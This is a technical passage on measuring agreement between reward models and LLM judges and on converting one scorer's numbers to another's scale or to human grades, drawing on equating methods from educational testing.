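The amount of variation also depends on the type of prompt. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten preference models trained under identical conditions, with scores on a scale of 1 to 20. Even the gap between the accepted and rejected responses' scores varied from model to model. Its variance averaged 2.37 for chat prompts and 0.09 for reasoning prompts, or standard deviations of roughly 1.5 and 0.3 points. A single disagreement figure for a mixed anchor set could hide this difference, so it makes sense to report one for each type of prompt.

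### How far released preference models agree

Published preference models differ in their data, starting models and training methods, so they have more reasons to disagree than retrains do. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. A token is a word or fragment of text that a language model treats as a unit. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma.

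Kendall's tau was positive for all 45 pairs of models, but varied considerably. Of two models from the same developer, the Gemma-based one scored variants of "love" and "wonder" highest, while the Llama-based one scored variants of "freedom" highest. The researchers conclude that preference models are not interchangeable. Their evidence supports this for one-word answers, but many of the tokens were fragments of code or punctuation that no system would offer as a response. The tau values therefore don't measure how often the models would disagree about two reasonable paragraphs.

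Models that placed close together on RewardBench also tended to rank the tokens similarly. Either their benchmark positions or a shared base model could explain this, because neighbours on the leaderboard often had the same base model. The models in 2nd, 3rd and 5th place were all based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and those in 10th, 11th and 12th on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With only ten models, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

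Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, isolated the effect of the starting model by training their own preference models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The Llama models still favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". A team that keeps its preference data but moves to a newer language model can expect some changes in ranking.

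Scorers can agree more closely on full responses. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compares five released preference models with a scorer that adds up weighted grades for 89 behaviours. On about 800 responses to harmful requests, one version of this scorer had Spearman correlations of 0.69 to 0.91 with the released models when Gemma or Qwen did the grading, and 0.37 to 0.50 when GPT-OSS did. The released models agreed with one another about as closely as they did with the Gemma and Qwen versions. These correlations appear to pool responses from different prompts, and the responses included outright refusals, which are easy to tell apart from full answers. Agreement was lower for prompts about politics, feedback on writing and job recommendations.

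Close agreement between two scorers doesn't show that either ranking is right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with classifier-like models that grade responses without writing any text. On criteria with graded levels, the two kinds of judge agreed more with each other than with human labels. People therefore need to check some of the pairs on which two scorers agree, as well as those on which they disagree.

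### When good overall agreement hides poor choices

Landesberg's study shows why agreement has to be measured within prompts. It used four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 graded each response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the grades with reference scores supplied with the data.

Across all responses, the judge's grades and the reference scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many teams would consider acceptable. After subtracting each prompt's average from both, the correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's grades and 81% in the reference scores. Much of the overall agreement was therefore about which prompts had received good responses, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. The judge picked the best of four responses 31.6%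 of the time, and its choices improved on random selection by only 21% as much as perfect choices would have.

Landesberg then compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
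| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall figure was higher for every judge. Two preference models can also look similar because both give high scores to responses to easy prompts.

Ties caused part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades in the main study and gave both responses the same grade in 66.5% of pairs. On a separate set of pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier. In a stricter best-of-four test, direct comparison did worse than grading each response separately.

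The choice of responses matters as much as the choice of measure. Adding deliberately unhelpful responses to the main data raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the original responses apart. Similarly, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that preference models and judges matched human ratings less closely on responses of similar quality.

Landesberg thinks overall correlation may be adequate for comparing whole systems. That seems too generous when every system answers the same prompts, because differences between prompts can raise the correlation but cancel out when the systems are compared. Ranking the systems with each scorer and comparing the two rankings is a more direct test.

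### Why equally accurate scorers can rank differently

Accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench does not show which pairs a scorer gets wrong. Two scorers that are each 80% accurate could make the same mistakes and never disagree. They would disagree on 40% of pairs if their mistakes never overlapped, and on 32% if their mistakes were independent. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's scorers were about 65% to 68% accurate, so they would have disagreed on about 45% of pairs if their mistakes were independent. Retrains disagreed on only 15% to 19%, which means that retrained models share most of their mistakes. Scorers with different starting models or data may share fewer.

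Statisticians call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about individual cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) studies it in ordinary classifiers, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes ways to reduce it.

Published results sometimes show that two preference models disagree. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores from RM-Bench, a benchmark with easy, normal and hard comparisons. A 27-billion-parameter model from the developer Skywork averaged 67.6% and ArmoRM averaged 69.2%, but the Skywork model was 8.5 points more accurate than ArmoRM on easy comparisons and 13.7 points less accurate on hard ones. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 7.5% of comparisons, averaged over the three levels, and probably on many more.

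Style preferences are one possible cause of different rankings. In tests reported in *reward-lens* (2026), a Skywork model penalised confident wording and formatting, while ArmoRM rewarded both. If formatting has little to do with quality in a benchmark, both preferences could reduce accuracy by about the same amount, and the models could still rank a plain answer and a heavily formatted one in opposite orders.

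Pair accuracy is also a poor guide to pooled rankings. In another of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, the version with the highest within-prompt accuracy, 76.1%, had learned nothing about prompts' average grades. A version that had learned them was 75.3% accurate, but the responses it selected across prompts had human grades 0.12 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale.

For whole systems the mismatch can be much larger. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* compares scorers with human votes on 20 systems. The results for hard prompts include these three:

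| Scorer | Pair accuracy | Spearman correlation with the human ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| Baseline that favours longer responses | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.65 |

The least accurate of the three on individual pairs came closest to the human ranking of systems. Mistakes that affect all systems equally largely cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a preference for long responses consistently favors wordy systems. Changing the language-model judge also often changed the order of the models in *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests language models on marketing ideas. The judges' rankings typically had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels.

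## Converting one scorer's numbers to another's

To convert one scorer's numbers to another's, a team has both scorers score the same anchor set, then works out which of the second scorer's numbers corresponds to each of the first's. The simplest conversion adds a constant. Others also stretch the scale, match percentiles, or use human choices to work out what a one-point difference represents on each scorer's scale.

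Each of these conversions applies one increasing function to every score, so it never changes the order of pooled responses. It can correct a difference in zero point or unit, but not prompt offsets that differ between the scorers or a disagreement about which response is better.

Educational testing programmes have dealt with a similar problem for about a century, because they keep replacing their questions but need scores from different years to be comparable. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces their methods for this back to an intelligence test that the US Army used to select recruits in the First World War.

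### Building the anchor set

Both scorers can score every response in the anchor set. This needs fewer examples than giving each scorer a separate sample, and it lets the team calculate the correlation between their scores. This design is harder to use with exams because few pupils can sit two versions, and those who do may, unlike preference models, tire or learn from the first.

The anchor set should resemble the responses whose scores the team wants to convert, with a similar mix of topics, languages, lengths and source systems. If it contains only short questions, the conversion may be wrong for long conversations. It should also cover the full range of quality, because a set of uniformly good responses gives little information about how to convert low scores.

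Once the team has chosen an anchor set, it should keep using it. Bai and colleagues subtracted each preference model's mean over a held-out set of several thousand samples, but apologised that unrelated plots may have used different held-out sets. A score of zero may therefore mean different things in different plots. The team should also save the text of the responses with their scores, so that after retiring a scorer it can score the same responses with a new one and compare the results with the old scores.

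If the old responses are gone but a third scorer scored them earlier, the team can sometimes use that scorer to link the old scale to the new one. The team fits a conversion from the old scorer's scale to the third scorer's using their scores on the old responses, then fits another from the third scorer's scale to the new scorer's using a new set that both have scored. This assumes that each conversion holds for both sets of responses, which the team cannot test.

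Both scorers must also receive the same text. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed everything before the user's last message from multi-turn conversations, the score of the final response moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in the 17 models they tested. Rerunning three models on different hardware at higher numerical precision had little effect, with correlations of at least 0.9996 between old and new scores.

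Scoring several responses per prompt is useful for checking rankings, but it gives a less precise estimate of a scorer's mean than scoring the same number of responses to different prompts. Suppose the anchor set has 500 prompts with four responses each, and half of the variance in scores lies between prompts. The 2,000 scores then determine the mean about as precisely as 800 independent scores would. For a scorer with a standard deviation of 5.0, the standard error of the mean is 0.18, compared with 0.11 for 2,000 independent scores.

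### Matching means, spreads and percentiles

Take two new scorers, again called A and B. On the anchor set, A's scores have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while B's have a mean of −3.0 and a standard deviation of 5.0. The team wants to know which B score corresponds to an A score of 2.2.

| Procedure | Main assumption | A's 2.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | One point is worth the same on both scorers | −2.0 |
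| Match mean and spread | The two distributions have the same shape | −0.5 |
| Match percentiles | Equal percentiles mean equal quality | −0.5 if both distributions are bell-shaped |
| Match implied preferences | One multiplier per scorer fits all human choices | −0.75 with the multipliers assumed below |

Mean removal subtracts A's mean and adds B's:

$$b = \mu_B + (a-\mu_A)$$

where *a* is a score from A, *b* is the corresponding score on B, and *μ* is each scorer's mean on the anchor set. A score of 2.2 is 1.0 above A's mean, so it becomes −2.0. This is right if one point stands for the same amount of preference on both scorers. Here B's scores are two and a half times as spread out as A's, which makes that doubtful.

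The second procedure also adjusts for the standard deviations, *σ*:

$$b = \mu_B + \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}(a-\mu_A)$$

Since 2.2 is half a standard deviation above A's mean, it becomes −0.5, which is half a standard deviation above B's.

The overall standard deviation can be the wrong measure, though, because it mixes differences within prompts and differences between them. Suppose differences between prompts account for 45% of the variance in A's scores and 64% in B's, the shares that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found for two of their preference models. The typical spread within a prompt is then 1.5 for A and 3.0 for B, a ratio of 2.0 instead of 2.5. To convert the score gap between two responses to the same prompt, a team should use the within-prompt spreads. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) similarly normalises the score gaps from two kinds of preference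 model before comparing them, to remove arbitrary differences in scale.

Percentile matching drops the assumption about shape:

$$b = G^{-1}(F(a))$$

Here *F*(*a*) is the share of A's anchor scores at or below *a*, and *G*<sup>−1</sup> gives the B score with the same share of B's scores at or below it. If A's scores are bell-shaped, 2.2 is at about the 69th percentile. If B's are bell-shaped too, the answer is again −0.5. But suppose B's scores have the same mean and standard deviation as before, never exceed 2, and tail off exponentially below that. Their 69th percentile is then 0.15, so the mean-and-spread formula gives a score 0.65 points too low.

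Percentile matching needs a lot of data at the ends of the scale. In an anchor set of 2,000 responses, only two lie above the 99.9th percentile. The procedure also cannot convert a score higher than any that A gave in that set. Moses reports a long-standing recommendation to use the mean-and-spread formula instead when the two distributions have similar shapes.

All three procedures use only the distribution of each scorer's numbers and ignore which response received which number. If someone shuffled B's scores at random among the responses, the conversion would be the same, even though the two sets of scores would no longer be related. Anyone publishing a conversion should therefore also report the correlation between the scorers, both overall and within prompts.

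### Using human choices to set the unit

The most informative procedure requires fresh human comparisons that neither scorer saw in training. For each scorer, the team finds the multiplier *β* that makes its score differences predict the choices best, by minimising

$$-\sum \ln\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over the comparisons. A multiplier of 1 means that the scorer's differences already work as the Bradley–Terry formula says they should. A multiplier below 1 means that they overstate how often people agree with the scorer.

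Suppose the multiplier is 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B. A lead of one point on A then implies that 71% of people prefer the leading response, and a lead of 2.25 points on B implies the same. Comparisons within prompts don't determine the zero point, so the team still has to take that from the anchor set:

$$b = \mu_B + \frac{\beta_A}{\beta_B}(a-\mu_A)$$

This turns 2.2 into −0.75. With 1,000 comparisons and score gaps typical of A, the 95% interval for A's multiplier would run from roughly 0.8 to 1.0.

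Choice matching can give a different multiplier from spread matching even with unlimited data, because its multiplier also depends on accuracy. If B is a copy of A with random errors added, and the errors vary as much as A's scores do, B's standard deviation is 1.4 times A's. Spread matching therefore treats one point on A as 1.4 points on B. But on average half of any lead on B is error, so it takes a lead of two points or more on B to predict as strong a preference as a one-point lead on A. A team has to decide whether to preserve how unusual a score is, which spread matching does, or how strong a preference it implies, which choice matching does.

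A single multiplier may also fail for large gaps. Bai and colleagues point out that if response A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2 points, both leads can be well calibrated while A's implied 4-point lead over C is too large. Plotting the observed choices against the score difference is worthwhile before relying on a single multiplier.

### Do released models share a unit?

If preference models all predicted human choices accurately with the same formula, they would share a unit without any conversion. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured how close released models come to this. They took the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench in which most tasks offer four responses to a prompt, one of them correct. They turned each model's four scores into probabilities with the extension of the Bradley–Terry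 formula to several options:

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

They then sorted the predictions into ten bins and averaged the gap between the predicted probability and how often the response was the correct one.

More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This correlation was strongest for tasks about safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is less informative in those last two because a small error can make an answer completely wrong.

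A difference in units would produce this sort of mismatch between accuracy and calibration. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give the first response a 64% chance of being best. Doubling all four scores raises that chance to 86% without changing their order, so two models that differ only in this way are equally accurate but can't both be calibrated.

Still, this evidence is indirect. The average gap doesn't show whether a model's scores are too spread out or too bunched together, so it can't be used to calculate a multiplier. The correct answers also come from the benchmark, not annotators' choices, so a model could predict annotators well and still look badly calibrated.

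The formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four, without taking exponentials. For the scores above, that would give "probabilities" of 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%, and adding a constant to every score would change them. This is probably a notation error, since the paper elsewhere describes taking exponentials of such outputs.

### Why regression is not a conversion

If the anchor set provides a pair of scores for every response, it is tempting to fit a regression that predicts B's score from A's. With a correlation of *ρ*, the prediction is

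$$\hat b = \mu_B + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}(a-\mu_A)$$

With *ρ* = 0.7, this gives −1.25 for a score of 2.2, which is closer to B's mean than the −0.5 from spread matching. This is because part of a high A score usually comes from qualities that only A rewards, so the response's B score tends to be less extreme.

Regression also pulls scores toward the mean in the other direction. The regression that predicts A from B turns −1.25 into 1.69 instead of the original 2.2. Each step multiplies the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, by 0.7, so a round trip leaves only 49% of it. Spread matching converts 2.2 to −0.5 and −0.5 back to 2.2. A conversion in the strict sense has to be reversible like this, because otherwise converting a response's score to the other scale and back could change it.

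Regression also produces too few extreme scores. The predictions have a standard deviation of 3.5, compared with 5.0 for B's own scores. If both sets of scores are bell-shaped, a cut-off of 2.0 would pass about 16% of B's own scores but only 8% of the predictions. Moses notes that test designers in 1922 already recommended matching the mean and spread instead of using regression, because matching reproduces the distribution of scores.

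Estimating the score B would have given one particular response is a different task, and regression is the right tool for it. Its predictions would still typically be off by about 3.6 points over the whole anchor set, compared with about 3.9 for matched scores. If the correlation were 1, both errors would be zero and the two formulas would be identical.

### How developers have set the zero

Developers have mostly used the simplest procedure, which is to subtract each model's mean score. Bai and colleagues recommend this and warn against comparing scores from different preference models directly, because only relative scores have meaning. They also equalized the means of preference models of different sizes to study how well the models distinguish between good responses. They kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the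 threshold.

However, equal means don't fully justify using the same level for both scorers. In the worked example, if both sets of scores are bell-shaped, 31% of A's scores are more than one point above the mean, compared with 42% of B's. Bai and colleagues found that one of their models was well calibrated, which gives some reason to think their models' units were closer in size than A's and B's, but subtracting the means doesn't ensure this.

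In two earlier OpenAI papers, researchers gave zero a meaning by setting it to the average score of human-written text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a preference model on summaries of Reddit posts, then shifted its scores so that the posters' own summaries averaged 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the same step for a general assistant, with demonstrations written by hired labellers averaging 0. Both teams shifted the scores before reinforcement learning. The second paper's reason is that the shift does not affect the preference model's training loss.

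A positive score in these systems means that a response scored higher than the average human-written one. It may still have scored lower than the human answer to the same prompt, because shifting every score in the dataset by the same constant doesn't remove the prompt offsets. Zero is also not a high standard. On a 7-point scale for overall quality, labellers gave the top mark to only 23% of the Reddit authors' summaries, compared with 45% of those from Stiennon and colleagues' best system. Setting these zeros doesn't make the two models' scores comparable, because one zero is based on Reddit summaries and the other on labellers' demonstrations.

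Combining several preference models requires more than a common average. Free prompt offsets also distort medians and minimums, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues penalised the squared sum of each pair's scores. Here is a case with three models and two responses to one prompt:

| Model | Response X | Response Y | X after centring the pair | Y after centring the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
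| 2 | 5.0 | 6.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −4.0 | −3.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Two of the three models prefer Y, but the median of the raw scores favours X. Model 1 alone decides the result because its offset is in the middle. If each model's two scores are shifted to sum to zero, the median follows the majority. The researchers' penalty encourages scores to sum to zero during training. They made no such adjustment for models trained on labels for individual responses, since those labels already determine the level of the scores. They reported their models' example scores in standard deviations from the mean, which gives each model's scores the same mean and spread.

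Developers can now get a similar effect from standard software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an option in TRL, a library for training language models, that penalises average scores other than zero. The guide recommends centring to stabilise reinforcement learning, rather than to make two models' scores comparable. Its formula subtracts the average score of the system's responses to the same prompt. This removes the prompt offset altogether, so it looks like a remedy for scorers whose offsets disagree.

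### What subtracting each prompt's mean costs

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this remedy on their 378 HelpSteer prompts. They had two small language models write 12 reference responses per prompt, then subtracted the references' average score from each graded response's score. This did not change the order of the graded responses to each prompt. They then selected the top 30% of all responses (454) with and without the subtraction.

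| Scorer | Selection replaced | Mean grade of responses brought in | Mean grade of responses pushed out | Change in mean grade of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
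| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The subtraction made the selected responses less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on the 0-to-4 scale. Random selection would have produced an average grade of 2.83, and selection by raw scores produced 3.20 to 3.33. The subtraction removed about three-quarters of the advantage over random selection for the first model in the table and about a seventh for the last.

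Subtracting each prompt's mean score can lower the average grade of the selected responses. Suppose people grade two responses to one prompt 4 and 3, and two responses to another prompt 2 and 1. A scorer gives them 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 and −1.0, in the same order. Selecting the top two by raw score picks both responses to the first prompt, with an average grade of 3.5. Subtracting each prompt's mean changes the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 for each prompt, so the top two are the better response to each prompt, with an average grade of 3.0.

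Subtraction treats the responses to every prompt as equally good on average. Where they aren't, it selects fewer responses from prompts with good responses and more from prompts with poor ones. In the experiment, depending on the scorer, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated responses.

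The loss appeared whether the researchers kept 10% or 70% of responses. It also appeared with two closed language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which lost 0.10 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5, which lost 0.22. When the researchers used a separate set of prompts to choose how much of the prompt mean to subtract, the best amount was zero in every case but one, where it was a tenth of the mean. Weighting the prompt mean and the remaining difference separately did not clearly improve on raw scores either.

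Noise in the estimated mean causes part of the loss. When the researchers instead subtracted the average score of a response's graded siblings, the loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points with one sibling and 0.14 to 0.21 with three. They extrapolate that a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 points would remain with a perfectly measured average, so better estimates would reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

Two other tests gave mostly similar results. For instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, subtraction lowered compliance among the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. For news summaries, it reduced coverage of important content for five of the six models and hardly changed it for ArmoRM.

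These results apply only to selection across prompts that differ in how good their responses are. There would be less to lose in HelpSteer2, where people's grades barely differ between prompts. The researchers also trained language models on data selected with raw or centred scores and found no clear difference between the resulting models, but their judges were too inconsistent to rule one out.

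Subtracting each scorer's mean score for a prompt from its scores on that prompt is a good way to measure how well two scorers agree within prompts, but the resulting scores are poorly suited to a common threshold.

### When converted scores are interchangeable

Educational measurement reserves the word equating for conversions that let people use either test's scores for any purpose. Moses lists six conditions, which translate to scorers as follows:

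| Condition | What it requires of two scorers |
|---|---|
| Same construct | Both measure the same quality |
| Same conditions of measurement | Both receive the same text in the same form |
| Equal and high reliability | Both have equally small random errors |
| Indifference | A response of given quality has the same chance of any converted score, whichever scorer grades it |
| Symmetry | Converting a score and converting it back returns the original |
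| Same conversion in every population | Refitting on any kind of prompt or response gives the same function |

The first condition rules out more pairs of models than it may seem to. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Percentile matching would still convert scores between a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, but a response with a high converted score would often get a low score from the other model.

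Reliability is harder to define for scorers than for exams. A preference model gives the same text the same score every time, so it would seem to have no random error if we only repeated the scoring. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead reworded each prompt three times and found that rewording accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in their main models' scores. But retraining their small scorers changed the order of 15% to 19% of pairs. Rewording therefore misses most of the error that matters here, because a response's error stays the same until somebody retrains the model.

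Retraining also helps check whether two scorers measure the same thing. Suppose scorers A and B each correlate at 0.85 with a retrained copy of themselves, and at 0.7 with each other. Dividing 0.7 by 0.85 gives 0.82, an estimate of how closely they would correlate without the random variation between training runs. If the two retraining correlations differ, the divisor is the square root of their product. A result well below 1 suggests that the scorers reward partly different things.

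The indifference condition fails when the scorers are not equally reliable. A response whose true quality is 0.5 points below a threshold passes 16% of the time under a scorer whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 37% of the time under one whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. A developer whose system is slightly below the threshold would therefore prefer the noisier scorer, and one whose system is slightly above it would prefer the more precise scorer. Changing the zero point or unit of a scale cannot remove this incentive.

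Moses describes the conditions as ideals that real tests never meet perfectly, and some specialists have criticised them as vague or impossible. They are still useful for deciding what to claim about converted scores. Two versions of one preference model, retrained with the same data and settings, probably come close enough to meeting the conditions that their converted scores can be treated as interchangeable in many uses. Two released models trained on different data probably don't, so it would be more accurate to describe their scores as aligned on a particular anchor set.

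### Refitting the conversion by subgroup

The last condition is the easiest to test. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, start from the principle that a true equating function is the same for every population. If two tests aren't equatable, the function that links them may change with the group of people who sit them. For scorers, the groups are kinds of prompt and response. A team can run the test in four steps:

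1. Fit the conversion on the whole anchor set.
2. Divide the anchor set by topic and refit the conversion in each group. Do the same for language, prompt length and source system.
3. Convert the scores that matter most, such as the current threshold, with each group's function and compare the results.
4. Repeat the exercise with random groups of the same size, to see how large a difference chance alone produces. Keep all the responses to a prompt together, except when testing source systems, where the team should shuffle the system labels within each prompt.

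Dorans and Holland summarise the differences in a single number. For a score *a*, write *e*(*a*) for the overall conversion, *e*<sub>g</sub>(*a*) for the conversion in group *g*, and *w*<sub>g</sub> for the group's share of the anchor set. The root-mean-square difference is

$$\text{RMSD}(a) = \frac{1}{\sigma_B}\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\,\big(e_g(a)-e(a)\big)^2}$$

If every group's conversion is a straight line with the same slope, the calculation needs only the group means. It compares how far each group's mean is from the overall mean on the two scorers, measured in standard deviations.

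Suppose half of the anchor set consists of short prompts and half of long ones:

| | Mean on A | Mean on B | A's 2.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 1.6 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Long prompts | 0.8 | −4.5 | −1.0 |
| All prompts | 1.2 | −3.0 | −0.5 |

Responses to long prompts score 0.2 standard deviations below the mean on A and 0.3 below it on B. Lower scores are not a problem in themselves, because these responses may really be worse, but the drop is larger on B. The root-mean-square difference is 0.1, or half a point on B's scale. A team that used −0.5 as its new minimum score for all prompts would be stricter with long prompts than before and more lenient with short ones.

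Real differences can be larger. Across Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's 17 scorers, the drop in scores on longer prompts ranged from 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. For the two scorers at the ends of that range, the short-prompt and long-prompt conversions would differ by 0.37 standard deviations, or nearly two points on B's scale. Splitting the prompts by topic moved the averages by less than 0.15 standard deviations, but the researchers tried only two such splits, and a finer division might show larger shifts. Source systems need particular attention when one scorer rewards formatting and the other penalises it, because a system that often uses bullet points will then have its own conversion.

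A check can fail even when the scorers measure the same thing. If one scorer is noisier, real differences in quality between groups look smaller relative to the overall spread of its scores, and that alone will make the conversions differ. This is one reason the conditions include high and equal reliability.

When the conversions differ by more than chance, a team could use a separate one for each group. This would preserve the old scorer's treatment of each group, including any bias. If A's scores for responses to long prompts were unfairly low, the converted scores would be too, even if B had no such bias. Separate conversions would also change the order of pooled responses, since a score of 2.2 would become 0.0 for a short prompt and −1.0 for a long one. The team could instead use a single conversion and publish the mix of prompts and systems used to fit it, because a different mix would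 have produced different numbers.

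## Relating scores to the ratings of a human panel

By matching the scores of two preference models, a team can learn which scores correspond, but not how good people would consider a response with either score. To learn that, the team needs a human panel to grade individual responses on a fixed scale. If the panel usually rates responses that score around 2.0 on one model as "mostly helpful", the team can look for the score that gets the same rating on any other model. However, panel ratings have their own zero point and unit, which depend on who the raters are and how they work.

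### What a grade records

Each grade a human panel gives has a stated meaning. In the HelpSteer2 data, 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. A preference model's score of 3 has no such definition. The annotators whose choices trained the model compared pairs of responses and never had to say whether either one was good enough.

Grades also depend on how lenient the rater is. Suppose a lenient rater gives every response one grade more than a strict rater does. If each rater grades half the responses, the lenient rater's half will look better even if the two halves are equally good. If both raters grade everything, leniency no longer distorts comparisons between responses, but it still affects the average grade. A response that gets a 2 from the strict rater and a 3 from the lenient one averages 2.5, while a panel of two lenient raters would give it a 3.

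Instructions also affect ratings, because a rater who has to check facts will mark down answers that a rater judging tone would like. The mix of responses matters too, since someone who has just read several poor answers may grade an ordinary one generously.

Raters also disagree at random. Reliability is the share of the variation in grades that reflects consistent differences between responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate it at 0.48 to 0.78 for a single HelpSteer2 rater, depending on the method, and at 0.71 for the average of three raters on the validation set. Even a scorer that perfectly predicted the panel's long-run average grade could then explain only about 71% of the variation in the three-rater averages.

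### From a score to the probability of each grade

The step from 0 to 1 on a grading scale need not represent the same improvement as the step from 3 to 4. Ordinal regression uses the order of the grades without assuming equal steps. In its most common form, the chance that a response with score *r* gets a grade above *k* is

$$P(\text{grade} > k) = \sigma(\beta r - \theta_k)$$

where *σ* is the logistic function. The cut-points *θ*<sub>k</sub> increase with *k*, and the multiplier *β* sets how quickly grades improve as the score rises.

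For a scale of 0 to 4, take *β* = 1 and cut-points of −3, −1.5, 0 and 2. A response that scores 0 has a σ(0) = 50% chance of a grade above 2 and a σ(−2) = 12% chance of a grade above 3. Its chance of getting exactly 3 is the difference, 38%.

| Score | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 35% | 26% | 10% | 2% | 1.2 |
| 0 | 5% | 13% | 32% | 38% | 12% | 2.4 |
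| 2 | 1% | 2% | 9% | 38% | 50% | 3.3 |

A team can use such a table to say that a response with a score of 2 has an 88% chance of being rated "mostly helpful" or better. The team can also match two scorers by finding the score on each that gives the same chance.

The cut-points depend on the panel's overall leniency. If all four were lower by 1 for a more lenient panel, a score of 0 would have a 73% chance of a 3 or better instead of 50%. The cut-points also depend on the scorer's arbitrary zero. If every score in this example rose by 5, raising every cut-point by 5 would keep the probabilities the same. The team therefore has to refit the cut-points if the scorer or the panel changes.

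A single set of cut-points cannot correct for offsets that vary between prompts. If the raters' grades don't vary in the same way, the best-fitting *β* shrinks, and the predictions for all scores move towards the overall mix of grades. The formula also uses one *β* for every cut-point, which assumes that the scorer separates poor responses from fair ones as well as it separates good from excellent. Fitting a separate *β* for each cut-point would test this assumption.

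The team needs a sample of responses with both scores and grades to fit the model. It should fit the model on some prompts and test it on others, comparing the predicted and observed shares of each grade for each type of prompt. The result is a prediction and has the same limits as a regression between two scorers. Average grades in the table run only from 1.2 to 3.3, so a team that substituted them for real grades would find too few very good and very bad responses.

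### Evidence that scores follow human judgements

Preference models can predict choices well on familiar data, as Anthropic's researchers found when they checked their helpfulness model's predictions. Scores are less dependable on unfamiliar data. On a separate evaluation, another Anthropic model, trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, made three confident errors, each time favouring a thorough but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the researchers had written the misleading answer themselves, whereas the model had learned only from machine-written replies. Training a system to earn high scores can also make predicted win rates diverge from observed ones.

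Accurate predictions of which responses people will choose aren't enough to work out what grade a response would get. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on how choices and grades are related. Their annotators first graded two responses for helpfulness, then said which was better and by how much. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in grades. When the preference was slight, the grades most often differed by one, and they differed by three or four for 93.4% of strong preferences.

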